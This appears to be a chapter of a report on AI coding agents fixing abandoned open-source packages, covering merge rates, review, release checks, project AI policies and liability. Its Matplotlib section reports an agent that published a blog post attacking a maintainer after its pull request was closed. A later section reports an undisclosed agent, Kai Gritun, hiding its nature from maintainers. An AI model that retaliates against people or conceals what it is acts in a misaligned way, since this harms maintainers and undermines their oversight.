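Maintainers accept most of the changes that agents propose. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that maintainers merged 71% of 33,596 pull requests by five agents. The rate was 83% for OpenAI's Codex, which opened about two thirds of the total, and 43% for GitHub's Copilot. It was 84% for documentation but only 64% for bug fixes, which abandoned packages need most. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of pull requests made with Anthropic's Claude Code, compared with 91.0% of human ones.

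Of the pull requests they decided on, dotnet/runtime maintainers merged 67.9% of those from the agent, compared with 87.1% of those from Microsoft staff and 79.7% of those from outside contributors. The agent's merge rate rose from 42% in its first month to about 71% in early 2026, partly because the team learned which tasks to give it.

Some pull requests are rejected for reasons other than their quality. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, spent about 100 hours reading 326 rejected fixes and sorted the causes into 12 groups. Among the most common were failing tests and problems that somebody else had already solved. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which one of the main causes was that reviewers stopped responding. Pull requests to an abandoned package all go unanswered because nobody is maintaining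 it.

An agent may keep submitting the same changes when nobody responds to them. In *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, a maintainer describes setting Google's agent Jules to work on two of his projects and then going on a cruise. Because he had not merged its first pull requests, Jules opened more each day. He came home to over 120 pull requests, which contained about five distinct changes. Jules had found real problems, but none of its solutions was quite right.

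An accepted pull request may have had no real review either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review. Someone may have read the code without leaving a comment, as Balter could with his own agents' work, but the record would look the same if nobody had. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes an owner who merged a Copilot change to two files after 18 minutes without commenting. It also found that projects accepted 37% of performance improvements from agents that were new to them, and 70% once they had merged 20 or more of an agent's pull requests. The rate may be higher because owners learned to assign better tasks or because they reviewed the changes less closely.

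A second human reviewer is more useful if they know the package well enough to recognise when a change contradicts its design. For an abandoned package, the only available reviewers are usually people unfamiliar with it. They can check the logic of a change, but they have to work out the intended behaviour from the documentation, old discussions and the ways that dependents use the package.

Many projects now use a reviewing agent as well. On dotnet/runtime, an AI automatically reviews every pull request, whoever wrote it. A reviewing agent doesn't get tired, and on narrow questions it can match a person. When Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether one pull request repaired another, it agreed with a human about as well as two humans agreed with each other. But a reviewer built on the same model as the author, and working from the same description of the bug, is likely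 to misread the description in the same way, so it would probably approve the rejection of empty labels. Using a different model helps, as does giving the reviewer the package's documentation and old tests without the author's explanation.

### Repairs after the merge

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues measured how often merged changes to GitHub projects with at least 500 stars (a sign of popularity) were corrected by a later pull request within 30 days. Over the same period, 3.7% of agents' merged changes and 2.3% of humans' needed such a repair. When only changes to the same projects were compared, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39. The agent that made the original change also made 70% of the repairs, and people made 27%.

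These figures count only faults that somebody noticed and fixed within a month, so they understate the faults in both groups. They also come from pull requests between December 2024 and July 2025. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the gap may have narrowed.

Other studies differ on how large the gap is. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed 182 projects and found that agents' code needed about as much later work as human code, but more of that work corrected errors. The agents' code also introduced more security weaknesses and more vulnerable dependencies. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a study in which no agent's code changed more than human code after merging, although projects reversed changes by the agent Devin more often. The dotnet/runtime team reversed 3 of the agent's 535 merged changes (0.6%) and 33 of 4,251 others (0.8%), too few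 reversals to show a difference. Some of the disagreement may come from method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that a study's choice of how long to follow the code and how to identify who modified it can decide the result.

In all these projects somebody noticed the faults and could merge a correction. About half of the repairs that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted came within a week. If an operator publishes one fix to an abandoned package and moves on, faults like these will remain until a user finds them, and that user will have nobody to report them to.

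### Getting the fix into a release

An agent can write the release notes, choose the version number and start the build, but a correct fix can still go unreleased. In a February 2026 post to a security mailing list, Joe (2026) checked the status of several flaws that Anthropic had announced. The image library cgif had released its fix. Ghostscript, which processes PDF files, had corrected its source code, but its latest release was from September 2025.

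Projects that maintain several versions may also fail to copy security fixes from their main code to their latest release. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) interviewed a researcher at the company Orca Security who searches for these missing fixes. The researcher reports thousands of results, including some in well-known projects. He says that in most cases the maintainers knew they were fixing a vulnerability but neglected to copy the fix to the released version, a step that is often manual. Agents could do the copying, but they would need to be told which versions the project still supports.

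### What checks on a release can establish

A reproducible build produces an identical file from the same source, so an outsider can rebuild a release and compare the result with the published file. The developers of the Go language support this for their own tools. A match rules out the kind of tampering that happened with xz-utils, where someone added code between the source and the published file. It doesn't show that the source is sound, because an agent's mistake would appear in both files.

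A provenance attestation shows where a release came from, but it doesn't show that the release is safe. Nesbitt gives the example of Ultralytics, an image-recognition package that attackers compromised in December 2024. They altered a cache of files that the project's build workflow reuses to save time. The project's own workflow then built and published malicious versions with genuine attestations. In a later wave, the attackers used an old PyPI token to publish versions without attestations. A user who accepted only attested releases would have avoided the later wave but installed the earlier one. The attestations helped investigators find where the attack had happened. An independent rebuild without the altered cache would probably have produced a different file, which would have exposed the first wave.

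Some developers also set a waiting period, or cooldown, so that their tools refuse any version younger than, say, seven days. The delay gives scanners and other users time to spot malware. In May 2026 a contributor to Nx, a set of tools for building software, installed a malicious dependency 77 minutes after its publication. The project had set a seven-day wait, but its copy of the installation tool pnpm was too old to support the setting and ignored it. The malware stole credentials, which the attackers used in a second attack a week later.

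After a waiting period, users know only that nobody has reported a problem yet. A seven-day wait would not have protected users of event-stream, because the malicious release of its dependency went unreported for more than six weeks. Waiting also protects less against honest mistakes than against malware. A scanner can recognise code that steals passwords, but a parser that wrongly rejects empty labels causes no trouble until somebody runs it, so the mistake would go unnoticed if everyone waited.

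The delay is increasingly risky when the new version is a security fix. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which leaves users less time to update. A rule like YUL's, which always requires the latest version, removes the delay but would also make an agent install a malicious release minutes after it appeared. Debian varies the wait with the urgency of the update, and also requires a package to build and to have no serious known bugs before it leaves the "unstable" collection. Nesbitt would like a shared, funded service to review urgent fixes so that each project doesn't have to invent its own exceptions. That seems the better approach for abandoned packages, since whoever wrote the fix may be unknown to everyone deciding whether to install it.

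### How many faults reach users

An example with illustrative rates shows how human review could affect the number of faults that reach users. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes to abandoned packages and 5% contain a fault, which gives 50 faults. If the tests catch 60% of them, 20 remain. Without further review, all 20 reach users, but if a person reads every change and catches half of the remaining faults, 10 reach them.

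In general, the number that reaches users is

changes × fault rate × (1 − share caught by tests) × (1 − share of the rest caught by review)

| Review after the tests | Share of remaining faults caught | Faults that reach users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 |
| A person reads every change | 50% | 10 |
| A person reads 40% of the changes | 20% | 16 |
| An agent whose mistakes are independent of the author's | 50% | 10 |
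| An agent that shares most of the author's mistakes | 10% | 18 |

The last two rows could describe the same reviewing agent. It might score 50% on a set of unrelated bugs in both cases, but that score doesn't predict how many of the authoring agent's mistakes it will catch. An operator should measure the reviewing agent on faults that the authoring agent made and that the authoring agent's tests missed.

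At ten minutes a change, human review of 1,000 changes takes 167 hours, or about 17 hours for each fault caught. As with checks on newcomers, that time is easier to justify for widely used packages. Reviewers could also spend more of their time on the riskier changes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that within a given project, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a repair.

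The number of faults that reach users also depends on how many packages agents change. If they change 3,000 packages instead of 1,000, 30 faults reach users even if a person reads every change, compared with 20 from the 1,000 packages without review. Changing more packages also fixes more old flaws, so it may still be the better choice, provided somebody remains available to repair the 30 faults.

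## Maintainers' consent and project rules for agents

Many open-source projects accept changes made with AI only if a person has read them and can answer questions about them. These rules need someone to apply them, so when the maintainer of a package has left, an operator who wants to repair the package has to work out what the maintainer's rules or silence permit.

### What projects require of AI-assisted work

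The LLVM project, which develops software for building compilers, lets contributors use any tools they like, but they must read and review everything a language model writes before asking anyone else to look at it. They should be able to answer questions about the work during review. They must also label contributions that contain a lot of generated material, for example with an "Assisted-by" line in the commit message. These rules cover design proposals, security reports and review comments as well as code. Agents may not act in the project's online spaces without human approval, and nobody may use AI to fix issues that maintainers have set aside for newcomers.

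LLVM's developers adopted these rules because nuisance contributions made with language models had increased during 2025, according to *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. A change takes time to review even if it took no time to write, so a contribution has to be worth more to the project than the time spent reviewing it. A maintainer who thinks a pull request fails this test can post a standard reply asking the contributor to justify it. If the contributor doesn't improve it, moderators can lock the conversation.

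LLVM has made one exception, for Bazel-fixer, a bot that uses language models to maintain the project's build files. LLVM's project council approved the bot after considering a written proposal. A project can therefore consent to a particular agent doing a particular job, but only if it still has people who can make that decision.

Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, also holds contributors responsible for what they submit. Its *Contributing guide* bars agents from opening issues or pull requests and from posting comments. The form for a new pull request asks whether and how the contributor used AI. An older version of the guide told contributors to make sure they understood any AI-assisted change, while the current one bars them from using AI on problems they couldn't have solved without it. Matplotlib may ban people whose irresponsible use of AI harms the project, or report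 them to GitHub.

SymPy, a Python library for algebra, requires contributors to disclose their use of AI and to understand the code they submit. The developers of SciPy, a library for scientific computing, took most of their policy from SymPy's. SciPy's *AI Policy* requires contributors to name the tool, describe how they used it and identify the generated code. SciPy rejects any pull request without this disclosure. Contributors also may not use AI to write their comments in discussions, except to translate or correct grammar.

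Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, compared the policies of six organisations as of early May. They rated each policy from 0 to 5 on disclosure, responsibility, human oversight, licensing, enforcement and protection of maintainers' time, then added up the ratings.

| Organisation | Disclosure of AI use | Rule on agents acting alone | Total out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
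| LLVM | Mandatory, with a label | Banned | 20 |
| Matplotlib | Conditional | Banned | 18 |
| OpenInfra (cloud software) | Mandatory, with two kinds of label | None | 18 |
| SymPy | Mandatory | None | 12 |
| Apache Software Foundation | Recommended | None | 10 |
| Linux Foundation | Not covered | None | 7 |

The totals are only a rough guide. Apache and the Linux Foundation scored low largely because their guidance deals with copyright and licensing, which concern their lawyers more than their reviewers. LLVM got full marks for oversight partly because Manita and Amari understood its policy to require answers "without referring back to the AI", but the policy requires only that contributors be able to answer. The individual ratings are more useful. Only two of the six organisations had a rule for agents acting on their own, and none limited how many pull requests one contributor could open.

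### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun and the name MJ Rathbun tested Matplotlib's rule. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets almost anyone set up an autonomous agent. Willison (2026) reported on his blog that the account opened a pull request in response to an issue labelled "Good first issue", which described a small speed improvement.

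Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. He had found the improvement himself, and writing it up for newcomers had taken him longer than making the change would have. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) writes that the agent then published a 1,100-word blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice and insecurity. It linked to the post from the pull request. Axios reported that the agent apologised the next day and promised to read projects' policies before contributing.

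Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Some readers asked why he hadn't merged good code. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and too machine-dependent, so they wouldn't have merged it from anyone. Matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month, according to Shambaugh, quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), so even a small change can affect many programs.

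The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. He had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. A file describing the agent's personality included the instruction "Don't stand down." When the agent told him about a comment on a pull request, he usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". He denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. He responded to the complaints only by telling the agent to act more professionally, and he left it running for six days after the post appeared.

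Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence for the first explanation is that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours into that stretch. But the operator's version of events can't be verified, and the operator had an obvious reason to play down his part.

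The operator met only part of Bovens's definition of accountability. He gave an explanation, and Shambaugh could judge it, but nobody knew who should face the consequences. Shambaugh contrasts this with the response of the news site Ars Technica, which had covered the story using quotations an AI invented and attributed to him. Readers knew whom to blame, so the site admitted the error and its reporter apologised.

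A comment posted from the agent's account defended the operator by saying that his guidance about dealing with maintainers came only after the attack. This defence is weak because the operator gave the agent a blog and a GitHub account, and told it not to ask him before replying to people. He could have required the agent to get his approval for each post, as LLVM's policy would have required for anything it sent to that project.

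### When no human contributor appears

The same agent also sent a pull request to SymPy. The project had adopted its AI policy only weeks earlier, and the policy made the contributor responsible without addressing the possibility that the contributor might not be human. The responsible party could be the agent, which has no reputation or money to lose and can't be made to answer for its actions, or the operator, whom the project would have to identify. Manita and Amari quote a SymPy discussion in which the problem was that "no human will be held accountable".

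SymPy's contributors recognised the account and rejected the pull request anyway. Manita, who is also a SymPy contributor, then proposed banning autonomous agents and adding a checkbox for contributors to confirm that a human had checked the work. SymPy closed his proposal in March without adopting it, and the issue was still open in May. His stake in the debate calls for some caution about how much weight the paper gives this gap, but the gap is clear from the wording. SciPy's policy, for example, does ban agents that submit pull requests by themselves.

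Banning agents' pull requests gives maintainers a clear reason to reject them, but it doesn't identify the operator if a maintainer merges one by mistake and it does harm. A tick box wouldn't identify the operator either, since an agent can tick it. Drupal, which makes software for running websites, wants every contribution to be "something a real person stands behind". To enforce that, a project would need a way to reach the person, and preferably to confirm who they are.

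Shambaugh wants rules that make operators liable for their agents and make agents traceable to their operators, with platforms such as GitHub responsible for enforcement. Few volunteer projects could enforce such rules themselves. Requiring accounts to be traceable would also affect human volunteers who contribute under pseudonyms, often for good reasons. A project could limit the intrusion by asking for a verified contact only when someone requests write access or publish rights, or when an account sends changes to dozens of projects at once.

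### Kai Gritun and undisclosed agents

Shambaugh could enforce Matplotlib's rule because the agent was easy to recognise. Willison noticed that its profile had crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, which are common among OpenClaw agents. Another account active that month, Kai Gritun, didn't identify itself as an agent on its GitHub profile.

An AI agent called Kai Gritun opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories within two weeks of its account's creation on 1 February, according to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*. Twenty-two projects accepted some of its code. One developer learned that Kai Gritun was an AI agent only because it emailed him to ask for paid work. In such emails, the agent cited its merged pull requests as evidence of its ability.

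Even if all the changes were sound, a maintainer who didn't know that an agent was involved couldn't ask who operated it or apply any rule about agents. Disclosure rules mostly bind people who are willing to be honest, and an operator who wants to build a reputation quickly has a reason not to disclose. A maintainer could still have checked the account's age and how many projects it was contributing to, both of which are public on GitHub.

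### How much AI use developers declare

Many developers declare their use of AI, usually in the commit history. Nesbitt (2026) searched the histories of 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most used packages in sixteen registries. He counted a commit if its author was a known AI agent, or if it listed an AI tool as co-author, named one in an "Assisted-by" line, or used a format that a particular tool adds to credit itself. The share of commits that met at least one of these criteria rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. For the whole year it was 2.93%, or 17,279 of 589,798 commits.

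These figures are a minimum, because the scan couldn't detect undeclared AI use. Nesbitt also ignored tool names in the ordinary text of commit messages and didn't collect declarations that some developers store separately from the commit. Undeclared use seems to be common, since 125 of the 353 repositories he found with instruction files for AI agents had no marked commit all year. Some of their maintainers may have written instructions that nobody used, but others probably used agents without declaring it.

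Almost all of the increase came from people crediting an AI assistant. Commits with an agent as the author began the year at 0.40% of the total, peaked at 1.33%, and ended the year at 0.41%. Much of the growth came from Anthropic's Claude Code, which developers listed as co-author on 97 commits in December and 2,037 in March. If developers switched to a tool that leaves no marker, the figure would fall even if they used AI just as much.

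Declared use was also uneven. Ten repositories accounted for 40.8% of the marked commits. Of the 3,533 repositories with any commits that year, only 687 had a marked one. Another 2,149 repositories had no commits to examine, so the figures describe maintained packages and give almost no information about abandoned ones.

### The dispute at Void Linux

Disclosure can also get an honest contributor into trouble. In September 2026, Andrea Brancaleoni, a long-time contributor to the Void Linux distribution, was preparing to upgrade the Go programming language. He published a detailed comparison of the packages the new version would affect, and said during the discussion that he had produced it with AI.

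Linuxiac's *113 Void Linux Packages Orphaned Following AI Policy Dispute* (2026) explains that Void allows AI for research and learning, but contributors must personally write everything they submit, including code, comments and descriptions. Brancaleoni argued that he had reviewed the text and understood it. Another contributor replied that this wasn't enough because the text still came from an AI, an objection that didn't depend on whether the comparison was accurate.

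Brancaleoni then gave up all 113 packages he maintained, and Void marked them as orphaned. They included Void's packages of Kubernetes and Terraform, which many companies use to run their servers. Void kept distributing them, and any other contributor could take them over. The original software projects were unaffected, so orphaning 113 packages did less immediate harm than it sounds.

Void's rule was clear, and a project is entitled to prefer human writing. But LLVM, which asks contributors to review and label generated text, would probably have accepted the comparison. And if Brancaleoni had kept quiet about the AI, the discussion might never have turned to Void's policy. Some contributors will learn to hide their use of AI if they are more likely to be punished for disclosing it than caught hiding it. For work that someone has checked, LLVM's approach gives maintainers better information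 about how it was made.

### Projects that want users but not their code

Some maintainers use agents heavily themselves and no longer want code from outsiders, whether or not it was written with AI. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) describes five such projects, found during a study of the AI policies of 209 projects.

Ladybird, a web browser, doesn't accept public pull requests but welcomes bug reports, testing and technical discussion. OpenAI accepts outside code for its coding agent Codex by invitation only. At Swamp and Symfony Language Tools, outsiders can report problems, and the projects' own developers and agents fix them. Ghostty, a terminal program, lets new contributors open pull requests freely once a maintainer has vouched for them.

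Robles and German's explanation is that a maintainer who understands a problem can now have an agent write the fix in less time than it takes to review a stranger's version. An outsider's knowledge of the problem is still useful, but their code is less useful than it used to be. GitHub has made the restriction easier to apply. Since February 2026 it has let owners turn off pull requests or limit them to collaborators, and it later added limits on the number that outsiders can open.

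Robles and German call these projects stewardship communities, with the existing maintainers as the stewards. They worry about who will succeed those maintainers. Outsiders have traditionally become maintainers by contributing code, getting it reviewed and gradually taking on more responsibility, but a single maintainer with good agents can keep a project looking healthy while nobody else learns how it works.

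The effect may take years to appear, and five examples can't show how large it will be. But Avelino and colleagues found that past contributors often revive deserted projects, which gives the concern some support. A project that accepts no outside code will have fewer such people when its maintainer disappears. Ghostty's arrangement deals with this better than a complete ban because it still gives newcomers a way to start contributing.

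### Why an open licence is not enough

An operator who wants to repair an abandoned package may find no contribution policy at all, or one that nobody is left to apply. There is still an argument for getting the maintainer's consent, and it turns on the package's name:

1. An open-source licence allows anyone to copy the code, change it and share the result.
2. The package's name carries trust that users have given to particular people, and the licence doesn't transfer that trust to anyone else.
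3. A maintainer's silence isn't permission to use it.
4. An operator may therefore publish a repair as a fork, but needs permission to publish it under the original name.

A maintainer who releases code under an open licence allows anyone to fork and change it, including people who use AI, and the licence usually disclaims responsibility for the result. Robles and German add that the licence doesn't give anyone a right to take part in the original project or to have a change reviewed.

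The claim about trust is more debatable. Most people who install a small utility get it through another package and have never heard of its author. They may be trusting the registry, or the package's record of working without problems so far. But whoever published the earlier releases built that record, and a new publisher benefits from it without having earned it, as the attacker did with event-stream.

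That case also shows a problem with relying on the owner's consent, because the attacker had it. If the trust comes from users, the owner can't transfer it for them. Users should at least learn that the publisher has changed, ideally before their tools install the next release automatically. The owner's consent is a reasonable minimum, but it doesn't replace checks on the newcomer or the code.

Maintainers may be silent for many reasons. In Ryu (2026), *AI-assisted SymPy audit*, a discussion of bugs found with AI, a SymPy reviewer wrote that he skipped most new pull requests because there were so many, and that most no longer got a single comment. SymPy is an active project, but a newcomer could easily conclude that it was abandoned. Other maintainers are ill, busy or taking a long break, and may return to find a stranger publishing in their place.

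An owner's silence is neither consent nor refusal, and treating it as refusal would give every absent owner a permanent veto. Registries can avoid guessing what an absent owner wants by setting transfer rules in advance. Anyone who publishes on PyPI today accepts its public transfer rules, but on npm an operator still needs an answer from the owner.

A human stranger to the project would need the same permission as an agent. Permission is a more pressing issue with agents because one operator may need it for hundreds of packages at once, and because some maintainers who would welcome a person's fix would refuse an agent's.

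When the maintainer does consent, agents can do a great deal under an existing name. *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026) is a CPAN maintainer's account of reviewing and merging that many AI-assisted changes across 20 repositories. He made 58 releases, and the work uncovered memory leaks and security holes that had gone unfixed for years. He averaged 27 pull requests a day, so some of the reviews must have been quick. But the releases still came from someone who had the authority to make them, explained publicly what he had done, and could be asked about a mistake.

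### Four difficult cases

An archived project is the simplest case because its owner chose to archive it. An operator can take that as a sign that a fork won't interfere with anyone's plans, but not as permission to use the project's name. The owner may have wanted releases to stop, or may have pointed users to a replacement. The owner may also still answer email, so an operator should ask before doing anything else. If the owner agrees, the operator can release the fix under the old name; otherwise, the operator can still publish a fork.

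If a maintainer has died, strictly requiring their personal consent would lock the package name forever. This would do little to protect the maintainer and would leave users with any flaws found later. Any wishes the maintainer expressed should count for a lot. Michael Foord, for example, had given a colleague permission to upload releases, which is good evidence of whom he trusted. Without such evidence, the decision should depend on what is best for the package's users, and a registry is in a better position to make it than an operator who wants the name. People who had worked on the project would normally have a stronger claim than a stranger with an agent.

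An abandoned package is harder to deal with if its maintainer banned AI contributions before leaving, because the silence follows an explicit refusal. Some bans are very broad. In April 2024, Gentoo's council unanimously approved a rule, posted by forum administrator Chiitoo (2024), that forbids contributing any content created with the help of AI language tools. Suppose the author of the two-hundred-line parser had adopted the same wording and then disappeared. The licence would still let the company publish the agent's six-line patch in a fork, but publishing it under the package's original name would use her reputation for something she had specifically rejected.

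Whether the ban still applies also depends on the reason for it. LLVM's restrictions exist mainly to save reviewers' time, so a similar rule loses much of its purpose when there are no reviewers left. Bans based on copyright or moral objections to AI don't depend on having reviewers. If the maintainer gave no reason, it is safer to assume that the ban still stands. For a small patch, the company can easily respect it by having a programmer read the agent's description of the flaw and write the six lines by hand, although a maintainer who also objected to AI-assisted research might not accept even that.

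The requirement for consent is hardest to defend when a security flaw is urgent. If attackers are already using an endless loop in a parser to take down websites, waiting weeks for a reply will harm the users whose trust the rule is supposed to protect. Nearly any maintainer would presumably want the attacks stopped. That presumption covers a fix for the loop, but not new features, a redesign or permanent control of the package's name. Whoever publishes the fix should say that it came from outside the project and whether AI wrote it, stay available to repair mistakes, and give the package back if the maintainer returns.

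People who want control of a package shouldn't be the ones to declare an emergency. In the xz-utils case, complaints about delay helped put pressure on Lasse Collin. Agents are also unreliable judges, since Claude rated far more of the Glasswing findings as serious than maintainers did. An independent security team should confirm that the flaw is real and serious, and review the patch, before anyone assumes the owner's consent. Even then, without a registry procedure for single fixes, the company could only offer its six-line fix as a fork or a local patch.

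## Legal responsibility for a faulty change

An agent's patch to an abandoned package can do more damage than the flaw it was meant to fix. Anyone who suffers a loss then needs someone to sue, but the agent has no money, the package's owner has disappeared, and the licence disclaims nearly all liability. Under both EU and US law, the parties most likely to pay are businesses that sold software containing the patch or held data that leaked, even if they never saw the faulty code.

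### What a licence can and cannot disclaim

The MIT licence, one of the most common for small packages, provides software "as is", without warranties (promises about quality), including those the law would otherwise imply. It also excludes authors' and copyright holders' liability for damages, whether the claim is for breach of contract, negligence or anything else. The Apache License 2.0 has similar terms for every contributor, except where the law requires otherwise. It also lets people who redistribute the software sell their own warranty, provided they take sole responsibility for it.

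The MIT license's liability disclaimer covers "authors or copyright holders." An operator who publishes a patch written by an agent may be neither, since US copyright law doesn't protect material that has no human author. A court might well protect the operator anyway, but the operator can reduce the doubt by adding a disclaimer in their own name.

No licence can exclude all liability. German law, for example, doesn't let anyone exclude liability for intentional harm in advance, and standard terms there can't exclude liability for gross negligence. Many US states also refuse to enforce disclaimers of liability for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. Nor does a licence affect duties owed to a regulator. Some of these limits appear in the EU's own open-source licence, the EUPL, whose disclaimer doesn't cover wilful misconduct or damage directly caused to people.

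A licence also binds only those who accept it. The company that installs a library has arguably agreed to its terms, but the customers whose records leak from that company's website have not. The disclaimer alone therefore doesn't defeat a claim by those customers against the library's publisher, though the claim may fail for other reasons.

### Why nobody can sue the agent

Courts can order payment only from a human or a legal person, such as a company. An agent is neither, and it has no assets to seize or to pay a fine with. As Manita and Amari point out, an agent also can't give a warranty and has no liability to insure. Many projects require contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their code. If an agent fills in the certificate without a human's involvement, nobody has made that promise.

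Employers usually have to pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* identifies a technical obstacle to treating an operator as the agent's employer. An employer is liable only if the employee committed a tort, and an agent with no legal duties has none to breach. The institute sees this as a reason to give agents legal duties, which would let courts hold the people behind them liable. In earlier advice to Congress, it recommended making a responsible person or company liable whenever a model acts without human oversight. Without such a rule, a claimant generally has to show that the operator did something wrong, such as letting an agent publish untested releases.

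### Manufacturers under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices supplied commercially in the EU. Authorities enforce it and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. It doesn't give victims a right to compensation. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers, meaning those who develop a product, or have it developed, and market it under their own name.

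The Act covers an open-source package only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Charging a price counts, and so does charging more than cost for support, requiring personal data for unrelated purposes, or using the package to sell other services. Donations count only if they exceed costs and the recipient intends to make a profit. Regular releases and funding from companies don't make a project commercial by themselves. The Act also exempts anyone who contributes code to an open-source project that isn't their responsibility, as the European Commission confirms. It doesn't cover a registry merely because the registry hosts packages.

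The company with the parser patch would therefore have no duties under the Act for opening a pull request. It could also publish a free fork without becoming the fork's manufacturer, unless it used it to make money. But if it put the patched library in a product it sells, it would be responsible for the security of the whole product, including the library.

Manufacturers must take reasonable care when choosing components. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, suggest checking a component's history of security updates, looking for it in vulnerability databases or running extra tests. An abandoned package would fail the first check, as would a finished one, but manufacturers don't have to perform every check and may still use such a package. If they do, they must deal with its flaws throughout the product's support period. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's independent summary, *European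 Commission guidance on the CRA*, this period is normally five years but can be shorter or longer depending on how long people are likely to use the product.

A manufacturer that discovers a flaw in an open-source component must inform whoever maintains it, fix the flaw in its own product and, if it has written a fix, share it with the maintainer. If the package is abandoned, the report and the fix may go unread, but the manufacturer must still fix its own product. It does not have to publish the fix for everyone else. A hundred manufacturers could each comply by having an agent write a private patch for the same library, and the version on the registry would still be vulnerable.

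### Which duties apply in December 2026

Manufacturers' reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and the Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duty also covers products that were already on sale.

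If attackers exploit the parser in December 2026, a company that ships it in a commercial product must report the attack. The Act doesn't yet require the company to have checked the library beforehand or to fix it.

In July 2026 the Commission approved guidance on applying the Act. The law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes the guidance as adopted, while cyberresilienceact.eu reports that formal adoption must wait for translations. Either way, the guidance isn't binding, and it didn't change the Act's dates. Deadlines did move for the technical standards that will help manufacturers show compliance. The two core standards are now due by the end of October 2026, two months later than planned, and most of the standards for particular kinds of product by the end of December.

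### When a repair makes someone a manufacturer

Someone who substantially modifies another company's product and supplies the result commercially takes on a manufacturer's duties for the modified part. A security update normally doesn't count as a substantial modification, even if it changes how the software works, because its purpose is to reduce risk.

The rules are less clear when a security patch accidentally makes the product more dangerous. The recitals exclude updates "designed to decrease the level of cybersecurity risk", which would protect an operator who meant well. But they also treat an update as substantial if it increases the risk, and the guidance, as summarised by cyberresilienceact.eu, exempts security fixes that introduce no new risks. For ordinary mistakes, it is better to judge an update by its purpose, because otherwise operators could not know whether publishing a fix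 had made them manufacturers until the fix went wrong.

### Open-source software stewards

Under the Act, an "open-source software steward" is an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping it viable, without selling it. A steward must be a legal person, so an individual volunteer can't be one. Certain foundations qualify, and so do some companies that publish open-source software without monetising it.

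*Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024), part of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, requires a steward to have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development, proper handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting. The steward must also cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part in developing the software. Authorities can't fine a steward for breaking the Act. A steward also can't put the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements, on the software it supports.

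The Act's definition of an open-source software steward, which requires "sustained" support, suits a foundation that looks after a few projects for many years. It is a poor fit for a foundation that uses agents to publish a single fix for each of 1,000 abandoned packages. That foundation would work continuously, but it might not give any one package sustained support. It could then have no duties under the Act, even though its mistakes could reach more users than those of an ordinary steward.

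### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives injured people a claim against manufacturers of defective products, expressly including software. Liability is strict, so the claimant doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. According to the Cyber Resilience Act's recitals, a manufacturer can also be liable for harm caused by a lack of security updates.

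The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, but it was never clear how far it covered software supplied on its own.

The directive excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes the patched parser for free is therefore not strictly liable, nor is a non-profit foundation in most cases. A manufacturer that builds the free library into a commercial product is liable for defects in the library as well as in its own code. It can't use the licence to avoid this liability, because the directive forbids contract terms that limit an injured person's claim.

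For most data breaches, however, the directive gives victims less than it appears to. They can claim for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work. The recitals distinguish destroyed data from leaked data, so a patch that wipes someone's family photographs could lead to a strict liability claim, but one that exposes their address and shopping history normally couldn't. Businesses can't claim under the directive.

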